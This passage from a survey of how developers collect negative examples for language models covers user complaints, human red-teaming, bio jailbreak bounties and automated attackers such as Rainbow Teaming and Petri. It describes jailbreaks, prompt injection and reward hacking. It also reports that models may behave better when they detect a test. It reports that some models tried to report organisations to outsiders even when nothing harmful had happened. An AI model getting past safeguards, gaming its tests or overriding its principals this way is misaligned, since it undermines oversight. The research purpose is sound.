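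Many other complaints are fair but personal. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has a reason to want a different answer, but the original recipe isn't a bad response to the question. A later paper, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), used a model to decide whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asks the same thing. The model decided that 47.9% should, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. If about 60% of flagged messages are real feedback and half of those apply generally, only about three in ten yield a usable negative example. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different data, and it doesn't yet allow for mistaken complaints.

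### Does training on complaints help?

In 2024, Don-Yehiya and co-authors trained a 7-billion-parameter model on praised answers, then trained it further on both praised and criticised ones. They reported a small benefit from the second step, which raised the rate at which automatic judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's by one to three percentage points.

Liu, Zhang and Choi got less encouraging results. They first tried KTO, a training method that uses single answers labeled "good" or "bad", on two small models, Vicuna and Mistral. After Vicuna was trained on complaints and praise from LMSYS, its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, stayed at 6.09 out of 10. Its score on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral improved on MT-Bench but hardly changed on WildBench.

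They then used the content of the complaints to train the small models. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, saw each complaint and rewrote the criticised answer, and the small models learned to imitate the rewrites. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also answered the same prompts without seeing the complaints. With data from WildChat, Vicuna scored higher on MT-Bench when trained on the rewrites than on the fresh answers (6.86 against 6.38), but lower on WildBench (23.4 against 28.0). The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow these requests less closely.

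The Meta study reports much larger gains. Jin and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 revise its answers based on users' follow-up messages, then trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO) to prefer each revision to the original answer. They also gave it a summary of each user's habits and tastes. An automatic judge compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's from the user's point of view. It chose the model's answers in 52.0% of cases after training, up from 32.5%.

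Several differences between the setups could explain the disagreement:

- **The use of the bad answer.** In the Meta study, training pushed the model away from the original answer. In the rewriting experiment of Liu, Zhang and Choi, the model saw only the improved version, so the criticised answer no longer served as a negative example. Jin and colleagues also tried imitation alone, and it worked less well than DPO.
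- **Filtering.** Jin and colleagues discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality data. With this filter, the gains were 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on standard benchmarks. Without it, they were 2.5 and 3.3, which is much closer to the mixed results of the other study.
- **The source of the new answers.** Imitating GPT-4o-mini improves a weak model whether or not anyone has complained, and this can hide the value of the complaint. The Llama model revised its own answers.
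- **The test.** The Meta judge knew about the user's preferences, which favours a method that learns from personal reactions. WildBench does not test for them.

Another comparison in the Meta results makes the complaints themselves look less important. When the model wrote new answers without seeing the follow-up and then went through similar training, its score on the user-based test still rose from 32.5% to 46.3%, so the complaints account for about 6 of the 20 points gained. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard benchmark, they added only half a point. Meta had also replaced ChatGPT's answers in the dataset with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on a competitor's output. The follow-ups therefore referred to answers that were no longer in the dataset, and the answer that training penalised may not have had the fault that annoyed the user.

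Jin and colleagues also report gains in reasoning, from 26.5% to 31.8% on average across four benchmarks, but that experiment used simulated users. These users pointed to steps in mathematical solutions that human annotators had already marked as wrong, so every complaint was about a real error. Developers can't expect the same reliability from complaints in a chat log.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in 2026 that complaints look useless partly because automatic judges can't recognise the improvements they lead to. They had two models revise criticised answers from real conversations, with and without the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller model fixed it in 53% with the complaint and 26% without it. For the cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, they asked a strong model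 to choose the better answer. It chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

The argument is plausible, though the figures from real conversations are weak evidence for it. A second automatic judge decided whether each revision had resolved the problem, and it agreed poorly with human reviewers on this material (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Agreement was much better (0.81) in an experiment where the researchers inserted errors into good answers. Complaints helped both models there too, raising the smaller one's success rate from 42.7% to 77.9%. These experiments show that a complaint can help a model repair its current answer, but the researchers did not train a model to avoid the same fault with the next user.

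Two other methods avoid treating every criticised answer as something to suppress. Peng and colleagues used complaints only to train their reward model, which then scored new answers that Llama 3.1 produced during training. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. When Llama 3.1 instead learned from a fixed set of answers it had written beforehand, the average rose only to 58.6. Complaints may therefore be more useful for training a reward model than as a fixed forget set.

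*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* proposes a way to locate the fault within an answer. For each token (a word or part of a word) $t_k$, it compares the model's probability with and without the user's follow-up $f$ in view:

$$\log \frac{P(t_k \mid h, f, t_1 \dots t_{k-1})}{P(t_k \mid h, t_1 \dots t_{k-1})}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gives the token, $h$ is the conversation so far, and $t_1 \dots t_{k-1}$ are the earlier tokens of the answer. A negative value means the complaint makes the token less likely. For the user who wanted only a yes or no, training could keep the "YES" and suppress only the explanation after it. Suppressing the whole answer would also make the correct "YES" less likely.

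### What the user cannot see

A user's reaction to an answer reflects only what the user knows. Nam and colleagues warn that a programmer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. Better classifiers can't solve this, because the user's message doesn't contain the information needed to tell whether the answer was correct.

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model learns from such reactions over a long period. The single-author study used simulated users and very small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained at night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. When the judge mistakenly accepted a failed attempt, it became a positive example that the model learned to repeat.

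In one experiment, the models handled customer-service requests from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which success depends on the final state of a database. The customer, played by another model, saw the conversation but not the database. A separate model read the customer's last message and accepted the attempt if the customer seemed clearly satisfied. It read these messages correctly, but in about 80% of the attempts it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. One customer asked to cancel all upcoming flights and said everything was perfect, although the agent hadn't done it.

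The larger models' success rate fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Bad lessons may not explain the whole fall, because models trained only on verified successes also declined, to 13%, and the difference between the two groups, with three runs each, was not statistically significant. The 80% figure is more useful to anyone collecting negative examples. A search for complaints would have missed all of those failures, and a developer who took thanks as approval would have counted them as good answers.

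Politeness causes a different problem, which a more careful judge can reduce. In Kongsilp's online-shopping experiments, users knew whether the purchase was right, but some thanked the model for trying when they gave up. One version of the judge counted these messages as successes, and three of the five models that relied on it stopped completing purchases. The next version first checked whether the message contained a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer real approvals. Kongsilp designed it after seeing the earlier failures, so it might do less well with real customers.

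Implicit feedback is therefore most useful where people can check the result, as when code fails to run or an answer ignores a length limit. It is much less useful for a false medical claim that sounds right, or a booking that an agent reported but never made. For some of these cases, Kongsilp suggests watching what people do later, since a returned purchase or a cancelled booking can expose a failure the customer didn't notice at the time.

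## Red-teaming by people

Users seldom report false answers that they believe or dangerous help that they asked for, so developers also pay people to look for such failures. Red teamers can test a model before it has any users, and the developer can decide in advance what they should look for and record. However, the developer usually also has to pay for the many attempts in which the model behaves well.

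### From recruitment to a record

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic collected 38,961 attempts to make its models misbehave (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). The researchers recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, two websites where people find paid tasks. They told workers to get the model to "say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and listed a few example topics. They chose not to define harm so that workers would use their own judgment.

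Before each conversation, the worker wrote a short description of the plan. At every turn the screen showed two possible answers, and the worker picked the more harmful one. After about four turns, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful) and moved on to another topic. Five conversations made up one task.

As in RLHF, each comparison yielded a better and a worse answer, which makes it hard to estimate the cost of the negative example alone. The better answer is not necessarily a positive example, though, since both answers may be harmful.

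The record of each attempt contains the conversation, the worker's plan and rating, an anonymous number for the worker, the type and size of the model, and an automatic harmlessness score. An engineer can see which model gave the answer, which a user's screenshot often doesn't show. Some records need checking before use. The researchers found a cluster of 916 attempts to obtain personal information, but some of the addresses the models supplied did not exist. Leaked and invented addresses look the same in a transcript, but only a leaked one comes from training data that the developer can delete.

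### What a successful attempt cost

Workers on Mechanical Turk received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least California's minimum wage of $15. Workers on Upwork received $20 an hour. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, which comes to about $1.54 per attempt.

Workers rated about 35% of their attempts as successful, so each success cost about $4.40 in wages. A worker on Mechanical Turk needed at most about 17 minutes to get one. The researchers estimate that engineering, model training and computing would raise the cost at least tenfold, to $44 or more per success. A company that already has a model and the software for testing it would not have to pay most of these added costs again, so another example would probably cost it closer to $4.40 than $44.

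Neither figure accounts for duplicates. Mechanical Turk workers earned more if they worked faster, and some reused a single sentence, changing only a word or two each time. This produced many attempts but few new failures. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, so the habits of a small group shaped the dataset.

A price of a few dollars per success is consistent with Yao and colleagues' claim that negative examples are cheap, but the study doesn't give a comparable price for good answers.

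### Disagreement about success

The 35% success rate comes from the workers' own ratings. To check these ratings, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers from Upwork rate each of 1,000 conversations. On the five-point scale, agreement between the original worker and the three reviewers had a kappa of only 0.32. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success (3 or 4) or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker, which suggests that people judge their own attempts somewhat differently than outsiders do.

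Much of the disagreement probably arose because harm was not defined. A written policy would help judges decide questions such as whether a rude joke counts, but it wouldn't help when they lack the knowledge to evaluate an answer. Some workers asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and the researchers could not tell whether those workers knew enough chemistry to evaluate the answers. A layperson could easily mistake a confidently worded but useless recipe for a success. The researchers suggest hiring specialist organisations for such subjects and letting crowdworkers mark the attempts that need an expert.

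The reviewers also labelled each conversation by topic. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying. Among these five, attempts to elicit non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because that kind of harm is less obvious. Anthropic reports in a summary of the study that red teamers considered attempts to elicit misinformation more successful than attempts about digital piracy. Reviewers often chose "Other", so the list of 20 topics did not cover everything the red teamers had thought of.

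The workers also missed some failures, despite making nearly 39,000 attempts. Nobody asked for harmful code, although the models had learned from code during training. When Anthropic staff tested the models informally, they found kinds of attack that worked but do not appear in the dataset. More attempts by the same people might not have covered these cases.

### Which models resisted

Ganguli and colleagues tested four types of model, each in three sizes from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters. The plain model had no safety measures. The prompted model had examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation in its prompt. The rejection sampling model generated 16 answers and showed only the two rated least harmful by a preference model trained on the workers' comparisons. The RLHF model was trained with reinforcement learning, using the same preference model. Workers did not know which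 type they were attacking.

The workers rated the prompted model no harder to attack than the plain one. Rejection sampling made attacks hardest, but the researchers suspect this was partly because it selected evasive answers. Such answers are rarely harmful, so a developer who counts only failures could mistake rejection sampling for a complete solution.

The most widely quoted result is that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types did not. This result depends on the automatic harmlessness score, and the workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. The score came from the same preference model that RLHF used to train the models. The larger RLHF models may have been safer, but they may also have become better at producing answers that this preference model scored highly.

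### Why the next failure costs more

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how much longer people need to find a failure after a developer has trained the model on earlier ones (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022).

The target was a text filter. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and the filter was supposed to block any sentence that introduced an injury. The filter failed when it rated an injury as safe. Under the contractors' rule, an injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted.

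The researchers trained the filter on ordinary story passages and improved it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote passages by hand that the filter misclassified, and a friend of the project organised a party to collect more. In the second, a language model paraphrased these passages. In the third, contractors used software that suggested edits. The three rounds added 18,910 passages to the training data.

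In the main test, contractors recorded their working hours for 14 days without knowing which version of the filter they were attacking. A smaller experiment compared their speed with and without the software. The table gives the average minutes per failure, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Original filter | Filter after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
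| With the software | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

The time per failure roughly doubled in both cases, rising by about a quarter to a third on average with each new version of the filter. Ziegler and colleagues could not report hourly pay because another company handled the contracts. At $20 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid on Upwork, the cost of finding one failure without the software would have risen from about $6.70 to about $14.70.

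Contractors therefore needed more effort to find each new negative example after a round of correction. One likely reason is that people find the easy failures first and training then removes them. The passages that fooled the final filter worked nearly as well against earlier versions, so most of these failures had existed from the start but were harder to find. If training had created many new weaknesses, contractors might have found those quickly, and the effort required might not have risen.

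The failures also became less serious. A researcher rated ten failures from each version of the filter without knowing which version they came from. The most serious one from the original filter revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the most serious one from the final filter only implied that a character's father had died earlier. A developer in this position spends more to find examples that are less useful. However, the contractors' skill may explain part of the change, since Redwood's own researchers could still find direct injuries that the trained filter missed.

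Borderline examples are also harder to check. Two labellers disagreed about 0.4% of ordinary passages but about 10% of those that contractors had written to fool the filter, even though they had the same detailed definition. Not every submission was valid, either. Labellers confirmed an injury in only 46% of the handwritten training passages, compared with 62% of those that contractors wrote with the software and 84% of those in the final test. Contractors may have learned the rule better over time.

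Better tools can offset some of the increase in the time it takes to find failures. With the software, contractors needed 26 minutes to find a failure in the final filter, not much longer than the 20 minutes they needed for the original filter without it. A language model that writes its own attempts to make the filter fail could reduce the time further.

The size of the increase may not carry over to chatbots. The filter was a small model with one narrow task. A chatbot can fail in many more ways, so a few thousand examples would probably remove a smaller share of its failures, and the effort needed to find new ones might rise more slowly. On the other hand, the companies behind current chatbots have done far more than three rounds.

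OpenAI checks that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resists jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods, and it adds new rounds of automated attacks. It also reports that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests taken from real use and human red-teaming. These comparisons are a good way to check that old failures stay fixed, but they don't measure how hard it is to find new ones. Redwood's final filter stopped most of the attacks that had fooled earlier versions, but contractors still found a new failure every 26 minutes.

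### Experts, bounties and contests

Crowdworkers are suited to broad searches because they need little training and are paid for their time or per task. For dangerous technical subjects, developers turn to specialists and ask narrower questions. OpenAI, for example, had the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate GPT-5.5's abilities in biology. Such an evaluation mainly measures what a model can do. It can also produce negative examples, but a high score on a biology test is not itself a negative example, because most of the correct answers may be harmless.

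In July 2025, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk to test ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer. To earn the bounty, they had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that defeated the model's safeguards on all ten questions in a set.

For a similar round a month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team to get answers to all ten questions with several different prompts. OpenAI could also make smaller awards for partial successes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the main prize at $25,000 but reduced the number of questions to five for the round that opened in April 2026.

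In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6. The increase is consistent with these failures becoming harder to find, but OpenAI may equally have become more worried about biological misuse or wanted to attract better researchers.

The prize is also a poor measure of what a finding costs, because it leaves out the unpaid work of people who don't win. If nobody succeeds, the company may pay nothing, however many hours people have spent. Suppose that 50 researchers each worked for 40 hours and one of them won $25,000. The average would be $12.50 an hour, less than Anthropic paid its crowdworkers in 2022, and 49 people would have earned nothing. Calculating the cost of each valid finding would require knowing how many people took part, how long they worked and how many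 of their reports OpenAI accepted.

A prize for the first success also gives researchers who find a weakness a reason to submit it quickly and little reason to document related failures. Developers who want a varied forget set might do better to pay for each distinct failure.

Other bounties cover a wider range of problems. Pinkston (2026) reported in *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting AI Agent Vulnerabilities* that OpenAI opened a public programme in March 2026 for safety and abuse risks that don't count as ordinary security flaws. The programme concentrates on agents, which are systems that take actions for a user. Anthropic has used outside red teamers and a live bounty to test its agents against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Successful injections would rarely appear among thumbs-down ratings, because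 the user may never see the hidden instructions.

An open contest, such as the one OpenAI held for ChatGPT users in 2022, requires less experience from participants and can accept almost any kind of failure. Someone then has to read many entries that may have little in common.

### Languages and cultures

People can only find failures they would recognise. All of the workers in the 2022 Anthropic study lived in the United States. Of the 115 who completed a demographic survey, 94 were white, three were Asian and one was Hispanic, and none were under 25. Ganguli and colleagues collected these answers anonymously, so they could not test whether workers' backgrounds affected which attacks they tried or how well those attacks worked. Background probably did affect what workers noticed. A worker in Ohio, for example, is unlikely to spot an ethnic insult in Swahili, or a false rumour that would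 be dangerous only in one region of Nigeria.

Red-teaming in another language requires people to judge the answers as well as translated prompts. For example, *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety dataset for African languages, had a team of 30 annotators and ten coordinators, with three native speakers and one coordinator for each language. The organisers recruited them through an African AI community, trained them, and gave them trial tasks. The annotators then marked each text as safe or unsafe and chose a category of harm.

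In languages where annotators agreed less, the organisers asked them to review their labels but did not tell them which ones their colleagues disputed. This kept people from copying the majority, though it may also have led some to change labels that were right. Low agreement can come from carelessness, but it can also come from differences among native speakers about what is offensive, which a second review won't resolve.

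The *AfriGuard* annotators labelled texts rather than attacking a model. A red team for the same languages would need people who can provoke failures as well as people who can judge them. If three native speakers must confirm each negative example, one in a language with few available annotators could cost much more than one in English.

### Effects on the testers

Red teamers and reviewers read a lot of hateful, violent and sexual material, much as content moderators do. Ganguli and colleagues interviewed content moderation professionals before designing the work. The researchers warned participants about the content, let them avoid topics they found upsetting, and encouraged breaks. Reviewers, who read conversations they had not started, could see a preview and skip the rest. They earned at least $20 an hour with no quota and shared a chat channel with one another and the research staff.

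The researchers asked the reviewers how the work made them feel, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive", and some people wrote that the tasks were fun. These results are encouraging but weak, because they come from 49 responses by 15 people who answered only when they chose to, and anyone who found the work distressing may already have left. The survey also did not cover the Mechanical Turk workers, who made most of the attacks and did not have the hourly pay or the support of the chat channel.

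Red-teaming can be frustrating as well as distressing. Contractors told Ziegler and colleagues that searching for failures was much more frustrating without the software. A contractor working unaided against a well-trained model can spend most of an hour finding a single failure, and the time between failures would be unpaid if the developer paid only for successes.

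## Red-teaming by models

Human red-teaming is slow, and it gets slower as a model improves. Developers also use language models to search for failures, because a model can write a test prompt in seconds and they don't have to pay wages for it. This can produce hundreds of thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so another model usually has to identify the bad ones.

### How the loop works

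A language model, the attacker, writes a test prompt, and the model under test, the target, answers it. A judge then scores the answer. The software stores the prompts whose answers score highest and uses them to guide the attacker's next prompts. Each stored prompt and its answer form a candidate negative example.

Much later work builds on *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which tested a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also generated the 500,000 different test questions, without any examples to copy. A smaller version of Gopher, trained on records of people provoking chatbots, classified 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) as offensive.

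The researchers then tried three ways to learn from these successes. In the first, the attacker saw five earlier questions as examples before writing a new one. The chance that a question became an example was proportional to

$$e^{r/T},$$

where $r$ is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive and $T$ was 0.1. A question that scored 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to serve as an example as one that scored 0.1. In the second, the researchers trained the attacker to imitate the questions that had worked. In the third, they used reinforcement learning with a reward based on the judge's score. This was the most successful, and in its strongest setting over 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply.

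A judge can also be a simple rule. To find leaked text, Perez and colleagues flagged any reply that shared 13 consecutive words with a training document, and 1,709 replies did. In a separate run of 100,000 questions about phone numbers, 3,206 replies contained a phone number. Of the 2,790 different numbers in those replies, 479 appeared in the training data. A developer can search its training data to tell leaked details from invented ones and sometimes to find what to delete. One offensive joke that the chatbot repeated appeared 546 times in Gopher's training data, so this red-team find could support unlearning in the sense of deletion.

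Other failures show up only across many replies, so a single negative example can't capture them. Perez and colleagues had the attacker invent names of social groups and then ask the chatbot the same questions about each. The chatbot was offensive more often about some groups than about others.

Perez and colleagues suggested unlikelihood training as one possible fix. It lowers the probability of the recorded bad answer, which is similar to the suppression that Yao and colleagues called unlearning a year later.

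### Why a search repeats itself

In the setting where over 40% of the questions succeeded, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker repeatedly generated one kind of question that worked. A developer who put the results in a forget set would have thousands of records of roughly the same failure.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, give two reasons why attacker models trained with reinforcement learning produce little variety. The training makes an attacker more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so it soon produces little besides a few early successes. The reward also depends only on the target's answer, so a successful prompt earns the same reward however often it is repeated, and the attacker gains nothing by trying new ones.

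Perez and colleagues had tried to limit the repetition with the kind of penalty RLHF uses to keep a model from drifting away from the original language model. Hong and colleagues found that a stronger penalty gives more varied prompts but fewer successes, because it keeps the attacker close to a model that was never good at finding failures. Sampling the attacker's words more randomly helped only a little, since the attacker keeps no record of its earlier questions and can still repeat them.

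### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues added that record to the reward. Their attacker $\pi$ receives an input $z$, such as a few sample instructions, and writes a prompt $x$, to which the target gives the answer $y$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big].$$

Here $R(y)$ is the judge's score, and the second term is the penalty for drifting from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The third term rewards randomness. The last term is the novelty reward. One part of it falls when $x$ shares many word sequences with earlier prompts, and the other falls when $x$ is close to them in meaning, so a prompt's reward falls each time the attacker repeats it. The weights $\beta$, $\lambda_E$ and $\lambda_i$ set how much each term counts.

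With these rewards, a very small attacker (GPT-2, with 137 million parameters) found at least as many toxic answers as earlier methods, and its prompts were more varied. It also found 196 prompts that led a Llama 2 chat model to give answers the judge classified as toxic, although that model had scored 0% on an existing toxicity test.

*DiveR-CT* (2024), which proposes another reinforcement-learning method, reports that novelty rewards increase diversity at first but work less well as training continues. An attacker can also earn these rewards without finding a different failure. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that adding arbitrary text easily made prompts look new, so they penalised long prompts.

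Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI separated choosing what to look for from searching for it. A language model wrote thousands of goals, each a particular kind of bad answer, with a yes-or-no question for judging whether the target model had given it. The researchers then trained an attacker model on these goals and rewarded it for staying fairly close to a varied set of sample prompts. In a further version, the attacker made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward if each attempt differed from the previous ones. The final version compared only the style of the attempts, not their subject. The researchers multiplied the rewards together so that the attacker could not do well by neglecting one of them.

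The methods were tested on GPT-4 Turbo using 654 goals that the attackers had not seen in training, with ten attempts at each. The diversity score measures how much the prompts differ in meaning.

| Method | Diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone, with no reinforcement learning | 0.24 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 96% |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 69% |
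| Specific goals and sample prompts | 0.11 | 89% |
| The same, with several attempts per goal | 0.15 | 86% |
| The same, comparing only style | 0.14 | 79% |

The attacker with the highest success rate had almost no variety, so a success rate means little on its own. Results also varied between training runs, especially for the novelty reward, where the reported spread (a standard deviation or similar measure) was 42 percentage points.

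The diversity score also has limits. When the researchers read the prompts produced with the novelty reward, they found them fairly uniform despite their better score. Their own attackers often ignored the goals. The success rates in the table come from a general moderation tool, which checks for any unsafe content. Judged by the goal-specific questions, the attackers succeeded in only 15% of attempts in the simplest version and 3% in the versions with several attempts. Sorting these records by their intended goals would therefore mislabel most of them.

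Specific goals are more useful when no general judge exists. In prompt injection, whether an output is bad depends on what the user asked for. With a separate question for each goal, Beutel and colleagues trained attackers with average success rates of 32% to 42%, up from 2% with prompting alone.

### Filling a grid

A developer can also choose kinds of failure in advance and search for each one. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten harm categories by ten styles of request, with one prompt in each of the 100 cells. In each round, the software picks a stored prompt and a different cell, usually one whose current prompt works poorly. A language model rewrites the stored prompt to fit that cell, and the software discards the result if it is too similar to the original. Otherwise, the target model answers the new prompt, and a judge compares that answer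 with the target's answer to the cell's current prompt. The prompt that drew the more harmful answer stays in the cell.

Each successful prompt fills only one cell, so the search can't fill the whole collection with a single success. It can still reuse successful prompts, since one that works in one category may need only small changes to work in another. The search did worse when the researchers made it start from scratch every time.

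After 2,000 rounds against each of two Llama chat models, about 92% of the prompts in the grid drew unsafe answers, according to GPT-4. This rate covers only the prompts that survived the search, not every attempt. A grid of 100 cells holds about 92 successes, or roughly one for every 22 rounds. Removing the filter for similar prompts raised the success rate to 99% but made the prompts much more alike, because the grid's categories overlap and nearly the same prompt can fill many cells.

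The search also discards prompts that work but lose a comparison. A successor, *RainbowPlus* (2025), keeps several prompts in each cell, and on one model it produced 10,418 unique prompts, compared with 100 for the original method. Prompts with different wording can expose the same failure, so the number of useful negative examples is probably much smaller.

Samvelyan and colleagues also used a grid to find false answers, sorting trivia questions by topic, question word and length. A judge compared the answers of a small Llama model with those of a larger one. This finds mistakes with little effort, but only where the larger model is more accurate, so it misses cases where both models give the same false answer.

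A prompt that works on one model may fail on another. On average, prompts succeeded about half as often on other models as on the model they were found on, but the rates varied widely. Prompts found on Mistral 7B succeeded only 1% of the time on Llama 2. A developer that borrows prompts from a public collection therefore has to run them on its own model to learn which ones cause failures.

To test whether the prompts they found could improve a model, Samvelyan and colleagues filled 15 grids with prompts that target Llama 2, trained the model on 12 of the grids, and tested it on the other three. The share of test prompts that drew unsafe answers fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they repeated the search on the retrained model, 39% of the new prompts drew unsafe answers, so new failures remained, as with Redwood's filter.

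The training in this experiment used positive examples, safe refusals that a larger Llama model had written for each prompt. That complicates the claim that negative examples are cheaper, because once a model can write acceptable refusals, a developer can get both kinds of example without hiring people.

### Auditing agents

Most of these searches test a single prompt and answer. Many failures take longer to appear, particularly in models that use tools or carry out tasks. An auditing agent is a model that runs a whole conversation or simulated task with the target and adapts to what the target does.

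Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool of this kind. A researcher writes a seed, a short description of a situation and the behaviour to look for. The auditor then plays the user, invents the tools and documents that the target needs, and reports the results of the target's actions. If one approach fails, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. At the end, a judge reads the transcript, picks out key passages, writes a summary, and scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.

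In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models each audited every target, producing 555 transcripts per target, and the same five then judged every transcript, producing 2,775 scores per target. The trial had far fewer cases than the 500,000 questions of Perez and colleagues, but each case covered a much longer exchange. One set of tests placed models inside fictional organisations that seemed to be doing something wrong. Some models tried to report the organisation to outsiders, occasionally even when the documents showed that nothing harmful was happening, as when a company dumped clean water into the ocean.

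Such a transcript needs more work before it can serve as a negative example. It can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and a score for the whole transcript doesn't identify the step that training should suppress. The passages the judge picks out help, but someone still has to decide where the target went wrong and how much of the earlier conversation to include. The average scores also don't give a failure rate, because many seeds don't try to provoke the behaviour that a given dimension measures.

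Petri also needs people to supply ideas. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic situations from scratch but good at varying one that a person had described. Petri saves time on the rest of the work. Recreating an experiment that had taken more than an afternoon to build by hand took about 15 minutes.

The largest difficulty is making tests realistic, because a target that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic compared the auditor's messages with those in a public collection of chatbot conversations. The auditor's messages contained the word "curious" 233 times as often as real users' messages did, and nearly six times as many questions per message. Some simulated documents also carried dates that a newer model could identify as too old.

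Later versions are meant to correct this. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced measures to make audits more realistic and 70 new scenarios. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Petri 3.0 Adds Realism, Adaptability to AI Model Evaluations* describes an add-on that imitates real conditions of use. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents a version developed with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute and lists over 170 seeds. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

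In a related project on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring, researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The audits' average win rate in realism comparisons rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. More realistic tests may therefore matter less for this failure than for others, although even the improved audits lost most of the comparisons.

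### How often the judge is wrong

All these methods depend on the judge, and people don't always agree with it. Samvelyan and colleagues had people and models label 100 pairs of prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. GPT-4 agreed with people 81% of the time and Llama Guard, a safety classifier, 78% of the time, nearly as often as two people agreed with each other (83%).

The results were worse in a test on a specialised subject, cybersecurity. An automatic judge classed every prompt in the final grids as malicious, while human experts accepted 80% to 94% of them, depending on the target.

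Anthropic gives no rate of agreement between people and Petri's judge. When the same model judged a transcript twice, the two scores had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, so the judge is fairly consistent, though it could still be wrong. GPT-5 tended to give OpenAI's models better scores than other judges did. Anthropic advises researchers to read a sample of transcripts themselves before relying on the scores.

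Even an accurate judge can return mostly mistakes if failures are rare. Suppose an attacker runs 100,000 tests and the target fails in 0.5% of them, so there are 500 bad answers. The judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the good answers. It returns 450 real failures and 995 good answers, so only 31% of its flags are right. These rates are illustrative and don't come from any of the studies. In general, if $p$ is the share of tests that fail, $c$ the share of failures that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, the share of correct flags is

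$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}.$$

The next table keeps the same judge and changes only how often the target fails.

| Target's failure rate | Real failures flagged | Good answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 3.7% | 3,330 | 963 | 78% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |

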